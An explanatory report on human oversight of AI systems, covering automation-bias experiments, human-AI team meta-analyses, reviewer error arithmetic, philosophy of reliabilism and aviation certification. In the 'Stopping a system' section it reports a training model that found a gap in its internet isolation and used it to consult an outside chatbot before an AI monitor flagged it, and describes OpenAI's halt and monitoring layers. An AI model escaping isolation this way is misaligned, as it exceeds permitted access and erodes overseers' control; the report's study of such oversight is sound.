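The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three blocks they rejected some of the AI's errors and were more accurate than it was, but they were less accurate than people judging without it. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed.

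Classifying each sound before seeing the recommendation did not help participants resist bad advice, although the researchers had hoped it would. Half of the participants classified first and could then revise their answer. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The standard error of that gap is about 7 percentage points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment.

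Those who judged first had already formed their own opinion, so a lack of information cannot fully explain why they followed the AI. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so anyone who switched to the AI's answer replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues found that the accuracy of the first judgements stayed about the same throughout, but participants lost confidence in them before they lost trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

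The study has important limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Participants did one isolated task in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other test results. The AI's accuracy always fell quickly and in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The researchers can't separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched images in the last block. Many participants were still in training, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants also weren't told the right answers during the trials, and ten sounds are few from which to notice a change. A doctor in a clinic would have more information about each patient, but would also be more tired and hurried, and might face a fault that was subtler or came and went.

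### Doctors who saw the results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments on whether learning each patient's outcome helps doctors catch an AI's errors. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels meant nothing. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

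In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether they were labelled "high" or "low". The doctors treated 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones. The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 for both groups, but the doctors rated it at about 70 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" ones.

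In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other, when the correct answer was 0 for both. They had the evidence to rate it more accurately, because the average doctor left about 19 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered anyway.

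Vinas and colleagues recognise that following the labels may have been sensible at first. The disease was unfamiliar, doctors normally work within established classifications, and nobody told participants whether the AI had been validated. These reasons are a good defence of the participants' early treatment decisions, but they are less convincing for the ratings given after seeing all 60 outcomes. The setting was artificial, and doctors know far more about real patients, so it is hard to say how often they would make this mistake in practice.

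### When people add value

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Both figures are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

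The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues show the difference. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

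That makes oversight least promising where companies have the strongest reason to automate. But it doesn't follow that people should stop supervising, because a company often doesn't know in advance whether a person or the system will do better on its own cases. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, whereas a supervisor may be there to prevent a few disasters.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported on 420 papers about generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the review, with only small human checks. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the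 AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, challenge the pessimistic reading of the 2024 analysis. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. When people received feedback and explanations of the AI's outputs, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two working alone, by 0.30. When people received explanations without feedback, the pair fell short by 0.31. An explanation may be persuasive even when it is wrong, and people need feedback to learn which ones to believe.

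The positive figure comes from only 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is noisy or late, which may explain why the doctors in the drug experiments learned so little from it. Someone checking pictures of birds can learn from each correct answer, but a single recovery doesn't show whether a label was wrong, so the doctors would have had to compare recovery rates across four groups of patients.

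### A thousand errors in a million decisions

The AI in both of Cabrera's tasks was wrong 27% of the time. Oversight is much harder when errors are rare, even with a fairly good reviewer. Suppose a system makes a million yes-or-no decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches 60% of the errors, and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions:

- correct overrides: 0.60 × 1,000 = 600
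- wrong overrides: 0.02 × 999,000 = 19,980

The reviewer makes about 20,600 overrides, of which 3% are right. The 400 errors they miss and the 19,980 they introduce add up to 20,380, about 20 times as many as the system makes alone.

The same reviewer would be useful if the system were less accurate. If 10% of its decisions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 60,000 errors and wrongly override 18,000 correct decisions. The reviewer breaks even when about 3.2% of decisions are wrong, because the number of errors they correct (60% of all errors) then equals the number of correct decisions they override (2% of all correct decisions). To break even with the original system, they would have to wrongly override fewer than 1 in 1,600 correct decisions.

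The review is still worthwhile if letting an error through does more than about 33 times as much harm as overriding a correct decision. That could be true if the error is a missed cancer and the override only means a second scan, but probably not if the override means unnecessary surgery.

The calculation may also overestimate the reviewer's performance. At 30 seconds per decision, a reviewer would encounter one error in about eight hours of work, but Bainbridge put the limit of good attention at half an hour.

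Choosing which decisions to review can help a great deal. Suppose a separate tool flags 10,000 of the million decisions, including 800 of the 1,000 errors. With the same skill, the reviewer corrects 480 errors and wrongly overrides 184 correct decisions. The total falls from 1,000 errors to 704, and 72% of the overrides are right. About one flagged decision in 12 is wrong, so the reviewer has a reason to doubt each one. But the other 200 errors never reach a person, and if the tool relies on the system's own confidence, they will include the errors the system was most confident about.

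Sterz and colleagues describe a related method for systems that sort cases into several categories. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This made the joint decisions more accurate on some tasks. The stated probability holds only while new cases resemble those used to set up the method, so distribution shift can undermine it as well.

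### Watching the total

A supervisor who can't tell whether a particular output is wrong may still notice that the system is getting worse from how often they disagree with it. Suppose a doctor, unaided, correctly classifies 80% of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is 90% accurate, exactly one of them is wrong, and so they disagree, in 26% of cases (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2). When the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree in 44%.

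Over ten patients, the expected number of disagreements rises from 2.6 to 4.4. Chance moves the count by about 1.5 in either direction, so a single doctor could easily miss the change. A hospital that pooled 1,000 cases would see the number rise from about 260 to 440, with chance variation of only about 15, and could detect the change without knowing any of the right answers. Having doctors judge first could therefore be worthwhile even if it never improves their decisions, because it gives the hospital an independent record to compare with the AI's output.

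The hospital would still have to find out why disagreements had increased, since the cases might have become harder or the doctors less skilled. If doctors and the AI make the same mistakes, the number of disagreements could stay low while both get worse. Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers can detect malfunctions better than busy doctors can, using tools that track changes in the mix of patients. These tools would complement the drift alarms a company sets on its error counts.

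Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. A classifier rarely fails obviously, because a "normal" result looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Someone therefore has to build a separate warning.

### Stopping a system

To stop a system, a supervisor doesn't have to know the right output, only that continuing is too risky. On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting models in its research infrastructure. Raj (2026) describes it in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job, such as a training run or an evaluation, receives an identifier. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room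 blocks further requests.

The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the default is to refuse all requests. None of this depends on anyone understanding the model's decision rule or on the experiment's own code working properly.

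The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an incident from September, before the announcement. A model in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and used it to consult an outside chatbot. A second AI model monitoring it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have saved little of that time because staff were unsure whether to stop the run.

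A rule about what to do when in doubt can speed up a decision. In August OpenAI said that it expected teams to pause an activity if they couldn't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so the supervisor can act on much weaker evidence. The rule is reasonable where a pause does little harm. A team can restart a job it stopped by mistake, whereas a patient may not get a second chance after a wrong override. Frequent false alarms would still disrupt work, and might teach staff to ignore alerts. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how often it uses the halt or how many false alerts have led to one.

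Other systems are harder to stop safely. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead, and people can do this if they have several minutes to work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and the possible harm is unacceptable, they should not build the process. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers more than 500 metres in 35 seconds. A central halt could keep the rest of the fleet on the ground after a crash, but it would be too slow to save a drone about to hit a wire.

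A halt also can't reverse what a system has already done, such as sending a message or copying a file. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) therefore describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the damage. During training, the company relies heavily on monitoring and on isolating models from the internet. The monitors are learned systems too, so human decisions about whether to halt a model depend partly on another model's error rate.

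## Whether proven reliability is enough without understanding

Staff who halt a model because a monitor raised an alarm rely on a record of how often that monitor's alarms were right. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record, however good, can justify acting on a system's output. Much of the debate concerns medicine, where people have long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons.

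### Treatments with no known mechanism

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. *“Just” accuracy?* recounts his argument that doctors often make decisions with no theory behind them because medicine's knowledge of causes is so incomplete. In his view, it matters most that a method is accurate and that careful testing has shown this.

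London adds that plausible explanations have often harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants who took them had higher rates of lung cancer and death than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. A hospital that rejects an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one that doctors can follow may therefore be risking patients' health for an explanation that is itself unreliable.

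*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. If a drug's proven benefit is enough to justify using it without knowing how it works, the same should be true of a model.

This is a good argument against requiring an explanation in every case, but it also sets a high standard of proof. A drug trial randomly assigns patients to receive the drug or not, then compares their outcomes. Most tests of learned systems only count correct outputs. A model could read scans very accurately and still fail to help patients if doctors overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. To meet the standard for drugs, a hospital would have to compare patients treated with and without the model's help. It could do this without understanding the model, but a high score on a test set would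 not be enough.

### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. A person with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a tree outside without knowing anything about optics or nerves. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025), a chapter in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning* (2026), which he edited with Giorgia Pozzi.

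On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that tends to give true outputs in most cases, which is more than having done so up to now. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán proposes three types of indicator:

- Technical performance, such as accuracy, tolerance of new conditions, and the past success of the methods used.
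- Scientific practice, meaning how far developers have built accepted concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the system.
- Social scrutiny, in which other people debate the outputs, test them and try to replicate them.

Durán compares this with the reasons for trusting a microscope. Its makers used the laws of optics, its users know how to observe with it, and other scientists can accept or reject what they report.

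BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, is an example of how the indicators combine. In 2020 researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Its search method had a good record, and it drew on known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with immune deficiencies. The researchers largely accepted the concern. Durán considers this debate part of what made the system reliable, because the debate established the cases in which the system's recommendation held.

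A much weaker example is the network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán treats as if it were the share of faces classified correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original labels corresponded to some pattern in the photographs. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not factor in. Durán concludes that its accuracy gave no reason to believe that a particular face belonged to a criminal.

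Computational reliabilism therefore requires much more than a good test result. It requires knowledge of the subject, though nobody has to know the system's decision rule. A network trained on raw images may have little of that subject knowledge built in. Durán allows for such systems if experts later check their outputs by other means, such as clinical trials.

Durán doesn't explain how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so two assessors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a system is reliable. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three challenges to the theory's viability.

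### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and it acts on a body that biologists have studied in many other ways. But a developer can replace a model overnight, and a model may also stop working properly when the conditions it is used in change. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the argument that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, while a model may perform much worse even in another hospital in the same city.

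Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This disagreement shows that the American results were not enough to establish Watson's reliability elsewhere, though it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong.

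Drug trials have a similar weakness, as London points out. Patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials, and doctors adjust for age or other illnesses in ways they can't always explain. A hospital can also keep using one version of a model and test it on its own past patients, which is much easier than repeating a drug trial. These measures deal fairly well with updates and with a move to a new hospital, provided someone runs the new tests.

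Proven reliability offers less protection against unfamiliar failures. If a drug turns out to harm people with poor kidney function, pharmacologists may be able to use what they know about how the body clears it to predict who else is at risk. That knowledge helps them judge how far the trial's results apply. With an opaque model, people may have to discover each limit by testing.

The knowledge that would help can come from outside the model. Sullivan argues that the problem is mostly "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the features a model relies on to what it is meant to predict or explain. In the pneumonia case, the researchers assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. A doctor who knew how hospitals treat asthma patients could have rejected that assumption without examining the model's weights.

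### Reliable over which cases?

Suppose a woman looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and correctly believes there is a maple tree near the house. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, use this case to ask what has to be reliable. The particular events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and her belief came from many types at once, including seeing, identifying a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Seeing is fairly reliable, but identifying trees behind solid obstructions generally isn't, because few obstructions are transparent.

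A reliabilist has to say which type counts. Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an answer:

- It must follow a principle, so that nobody can choose the type after deciding which beliefs are justified.
- It must give believable verdicts about particular cases.
- It must not smuggle in another theory, for instance by defining a type as "belief based on adequate evidence".

Conee and Feldman consider classifying belief-forming processes by everyday categories, scientific categories and categories that vary with context. Everyday categories are too broad, because a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are too numerous, since the same event is an electrochemical process, a visual process and much else. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

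The same problem affects error rates. Suppose a clinic tests a skin-cancer classifier on 10,000 patients and then counts its errors within narrower and narrower groups:

| Reference class | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 10,000 | 435 | 4.4% |
| Patients with dark skin | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Patients with dark skin, over 70 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Patients with dark skin, over 70, photographed with the old camera | 5 | 3 | 60% |

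A 75-year-old woman with dark skin, photographed with the old camera, belongs to all four groups. If the clinic's limit on the error rate is 5%, the classifier's measured rate is acceptable for all patients combined but far too high for patients with dark skin. The last group describes this woman best, but it contains only five people, and the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 15% to 95%. If the clinic keeps adding details, the group will eventually contain only her. Its error rate will then be either 0% or 100%, depending only on whether the classifier was right about her.

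Some philosophers hoped that statistics could pick out the relevant type. In *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson (2013) proved that this approach either gives no definite answer or makes reliability equivalent to truth, as it is for a group with only one case.

A group can also be too broad to be useful. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues found that a network recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses. For example, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. Few image classifiers would be reliable on every possible picture, yet many work well on the pictures they normally receive.

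In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop (2010) defends reliabilism by arguing that every theory of justification needs to solve this problem. Conee (2013) discusses that claim in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Even if Bishop is right, the clinic still has to decide which error rate to use.

Before the test, the clinic can list the groups for which a high error rate would be unacceptable and require the classifier to meet the limit in each, so it doesn't need to find one correct group. This takes more data. By the 3/*p* rule, showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, so 20 separate groups would need about 6,000. Like a stress test, the method also covers only what someone thought to include.

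### A verdict on one person

Even if everyone agrees on the right group, a fact about the group may not justify a verdict on one of its members. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated this in 1977 with a rodeo that has 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. There are no tickets or witnesses to show which ones. The organisers sue one spectator, who has a 50.1% chance of being a gatecrasher. Civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false, yet it seems plainly unjust for this spectator to lose. If the organisers could win this case, they could also win against all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid.

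A higher probability doesn't seem to solve the problem. If only 20 of the 1,000 had paid, the chance that this spectator hadn't would be 98%, but the organisers would still know nothing about this spectator in particular. A witness who saw the spectator climb the fence would give them much better grounds, even if such witnesses are right only 90% of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the difference is a causal link between the evidence and the fact. The witness reports a climb because the spectator climbed the fence, but this spectator's conduct does not explain the evidence about the crowd in the same way. Thomson also allowed the link to run from the evidence to the fact, as when someone's motive helps to cause an act.

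David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a test called sensitivity in 2012. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported a climb, but the figures for the crowd would have been practically the same. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also explained why the law should care about sensitivity. If courts fined people based on the crowd's figures, nobody could avoid a fine by paying for admission, so the threat of a fine would give no reason to pay.

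In Martin Smith's account, developed from 2010 onwards, evidence gives "normic support" to a claim if it would be abnormal, in the sense of needing an explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false. If the witness is wrong, there must be some explanation, such as poor light or a grudge. But if the spectator turns out to have paid, nothing needs explaining, because 499 people did. A claim can therefore be very probable and still lack normic support.

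Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a model that is 98% accurate predicts that they will default. The chance that this prediction is right can be much lower than 98%. Imagine 10,000 applicants, of whom 300 would default. Using the model, the bank refuses 250 people, of whom 175 would have defaulted and 75, or 30%, would have repaid. It also accepts 125 people who will default, so the model is wrong about 200 applicants, or 2%. Predicting that everyone would repay would be 97% accurate, because only 300 of the applicants would default.

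Even if 98% of the people refused really would default, for Thomson it still matters what the model relies on. Missed payments may reflect money troubles that will cause a default, but a postcode has no such direct connection. Sensitivity gives a similar result. If this applicant were someone who would repay, their payment record would probably look different, but their postcode might well be the same. Because nobody can state the model's decision rule, the bank might have good grounds for a refusal and not know that it does.

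Engineers can find part of the answer with a contrastive test, by changing only the postcode and checking whether the model still refuses the loan. But this doesn't fully test sensitivity, because people who repay may differ from people who default in many ways at once, including some the bank never records.

Smith's condition is harder to meet. Developers who accept a 2% error rate expect some wrong refusals and don't look for a special cause for each one. If the error rate is enough to explain an error, a refusal has no normic support, however accurate the model is.

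One reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, because people trust witnesses partly based on how often witnesses are right. This is partly right, but the witness still differs from the crowd's figures, since only the witness was responding to what this spectator did. Another reply is that a bank makes a forecast and doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Sullivan's examples suggest that this matters. A doctor may reasonably choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's identical twin, but a judge may not base a sentence on what the defendant's twin did. A loan refusal falls between these cases. It isn't a punishment, but it can greatly affect someone's life, and applicants can reasonably expect the bank to judge them on their own finances.

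### The decision to deploy

The rodeo organisers could reasonably use the same figures to justify buying a turnstile, because both the decision and the figures concern the crowd. Similarly, a manager who decides to fly drones is judging how many collisions to expect, and test results are the right sort of evidence for that.

They also pass the sensitivity test. Suppose a detector finds 30,000 obstacles in a row, and the manager concludes that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If it missed 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a run would be about 1 in 10 trillion, so the manager would almost certainly have seen at least one miss. There is also a causal link, because the detector's own behaviour produced the results. Only Smith's condition is not met, since a lucky run needs no explanation except luck. But that condition is too strict for this purpose, because it rules out nearly all statistical inference.

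Deploying the loan model is different, because the bank is deciding in advance to issue every refusal the model produces. If each applicant is entitled to a decision based on their own circumstances, the bank has to consider that entitlement before deployment. The worry about individual verdicts therefore applies to some decisions to deploy, but not all.

### Errors of different weight

Paul Humphreys argued that counting all errors equally undermines reliabilism, because one very serious error can be a good reason to stop trusting a system even if it hardly changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) uses the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its guidance software reused modules that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a number too large for the space available, and the rocket veered off course and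 destroyed itself.

Durán's defence first separates random errors from systematic ones. If a serious error doesn't recur when people run the system again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and they can go on trusting the system. If it does recur, they should look for a faulty indicator of reliability. If conditions have changed, as they did for face-recognition cameras when masks became common, they can suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If the indicator was wrong from the start, they should replace it with a better one. If an important indicator was missing, Durán relies on experts and other affected people to notice the gap and debate the output.

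For many learned systems, rerunning the system is a poor test of whether an error is systematic. A fixed image classifier repeats its errors, so nearly all of them would count as systematic, including trivial ones. A language model that draws its tokens at random might give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A second try would probably not reproduce the answer, but the model would be just as likely to give it in future. Durán's conditions also address when to keep trusting a system more than how much each error matters.

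A more direct solution is to weigh the errors. Suppose that for every 1,000 patients, classifier A causes 40 needless biopsies and misses 1 melanoma, while classifier B causes 10 needless biopsies and misses 5 melanomas. B makes fewer errors, 15 to A's 41. But if a missed melanoma is as bad as *m* needless biopsies, the total harm is 40 + *m* for A and 10 + 5*m* for B. A is therefore better if *m* is greater than 7.5, and most patients would probably agree that it is.

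Choosing *m* is a value judgement that doesn't require understanding the classifier. Sullivan connects such choices to inductive risk, an idea that Richard Rudner and Carl Hempel discussed in the mid-twentieth century. Accepting any claim could be a mistake, so how much evidence people should demand depends partly on how bad that mistake would be.

Testing is least useful for the worst errors, because they are often the rarest. If an error is a million times as bad as an ordinary one and occurs once in 10 million uses, it adds as much expected harm as an ordinary error once every 10 uses. But testers would need about 30 million uses without such an error to show that it is that rare, so they may have to rely on a simple backup or knowledge of what could cause the error.

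### Decisions that call for an explanation

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that people should ask which decisions need explaining rather than which machines should be able to explain themselves. Robbins's daughter owes an explanation when she hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts dancing, and it would be odd to demand that children in general be explainable. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine made the decision, but a move in a board game doesn't.

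A good record can't replace an explanation when one is due. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept her record as a reason for leaving it there.

Robbins thinks that opaque models are acceptable for decisions that need no explanation, such as a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and it recognised cardiac arrests about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins says that this program can't cause harm, because missing a cardiac arrest leaves the caller no worse off than if the program didn't exist. That is too optimistic, because operators might come to assume that there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one. Robbins concedes this in a footnote, and experiments on human oversight suggest that people do rely on machines in this way. Robbins is also too optimistic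 about a classifier for moles, describing its consequence as a biopsy when it labels a mole malignant, although a wrong "harmless" label could lead to someone's death.

The catch in the paper's title concerns decisions that do need explaining. A loan officer can judge a model's explanation only by knowing which considerations are acceptable, such as debt and income, and which are not, such as skin colour. Robbins argues that if people already know this, they can write the rule themselves and don't need machine learning. But people can recognise a bad reason without being able to write a complete rule. A bank may know that debt and income are relevant but not how much weight to give each. It could learn the weights from data with a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends.

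In medicine, proven reliability is enough for some decisions but not for others. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, accepts that a doctor may sometimes rely on a model only because tests have shown it is accurate. But suppose a model recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She and her doctor are supposed to make this choice together, and she can't weigh it properly if nobody can tell her why the model ranked this treatment above the others. The choice also depends on her own values, so no prediction can settle it.

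Current tools may not give her what she needs. A heat map can show which part of a scan influenced a model, but not what the model responded to there. Holm points out that doctors are likely to assume the model responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves.

Robbins says that decisions capable of causing harm require an explanation. Taken literally, this would rule out an opaque obstacle detector, because a missed wire can injure someone. A better test would be whether the decision is a judgement about a particular person, or a choice that person has a right to take part in. Someone refused a loan needs reasons in order to challenge the decision, and the woman with cancer needs them in order to choose. People living under a drone's flight path mainly need good evidence that it rarely crashes, and an investigation if it does.

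## How regulators judge aircraft software, medical devices and driverless cars

People who live under a drone's flight path can't check the evidence for its safety, so a regulator usually does. The regulator can ask how often the product failed in tests or how carefully the company developed it. It can also require the company to monitor the product in service, and restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Aviation regulators mostly control the development process, while medical regulators rely more on measured performance. California's regulator recently restricted driverless cars despite their very good record.

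### Why aviation traces code to requirements

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, defines five levels of rigour. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, Level D for software whose failure would be minor, and Level E for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

Most of these objectives concern how people write and check the software. At the stricter levels, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until each is detailed enough to program from. They record which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, and reviewers can follow these links in both directions. If reviewers find code that isn't linked to any requirement, someone has to explain why it is there.

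Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run. Suppose a warning should sound when an aircraft is both low and descending fast. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough: low and fast, low but not fast, and fast but not low. Code that never runs during the tests points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function nobody asked for. Certification also covers how software responds to broken equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

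DO-178C doesn't convert this evidence into a failure rate. No realistic test can show that software fails less than once in a billion flying hours, so regulators look for evidence that the developers searched for mistakes systematically. But tracing shows only that a program meets its requirements, which can be wrong. The flight-control software involved in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, largely behaved as its designers intended. They had let it push the nose down repeatedly based on readings from a single sensor, and those readings were false in both crashes.

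A trained network doesn't fit this system. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics companies, point out that developers can write the requirement "report every wire" but can't break it down, through smaller requirements, into instructions for individual weights. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, because a single test can give 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing. A test of ordinary code runs only some of its branches, but every input to a neural network exercises all its neurons to some degree.

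Engineers train a network on powerful computers, then run it on a much smaller one aboard the aircraft. This move can slightly change the network's outputs, which engineers can check by running both versions on the same inputs.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to supplement the traditional method with what it calls learning assurance. This means planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new cases, and tolerate small disturbances in its inputs.

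If the drone company had to meet EASA's objectives, it would first describe the heights, weather and light in which its obstacle detector will work. It would show that its images cover those conditions and are labelled correctly. It would document each training run, test the model on separate data, and give a numerical bound on how much worse the detector might do on new cases than in testing. Then it would freeze the weights and show that the copy on the drone behaves like the tested version. The company would also have to record data in flight for monitoring and accident investigators.

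These steps replace the link from requirement to code with a link from data to model. An auditor could find out exactly which images the detector was trained on, but still wouldn't know its decision rule. If none of the images show frosted wires, perfect records won't correct the omission, though a written list of weather conditions makes it more likely that someone will notice it.

EASA also expects explanations for the engineers and auditors who examine a model and for the pilots who use it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that when a model's logic can't be fully understood, EASA expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The drone's laser rangefinder would be one such measure.

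The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this application partly because a mistake would do little harm, which put it at Level D. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could presumably supply correct answers to test it against, whereas no algorithm can do that for pictures of wires.

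The FAA worries that a joint international standard now in preparation focuses on the development process and not enough on the finished model. It wants applicants to state the model's expected error, their confidence in its output and how much that output changes when the input changes slightly, then show that the deployed system meets those requirements. The FAA has long judged software by how people wrote it, but it is now asking for something closer to statistical adequacy. This makes sense, because it is harder to predict a network's behaviour from a well-documented training process than to predict a program's behaviour from well-documented code.

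Statistical testing can verify only modest safety targets. For airliners, the usual limits on a failure of the whole function are about one in 1,000 flying hours if the effect is minor, one in 100,000 if it is major and one in a billion if it is catastrophic. By the 3/*p* rule, verifying the first limit takes about 3,000 hours without a failure, which is easy. The second takes about 300,000 hours, which is possible with a large fleet or a good simulator. The third takes about 3 billion hours, which is out of reach.

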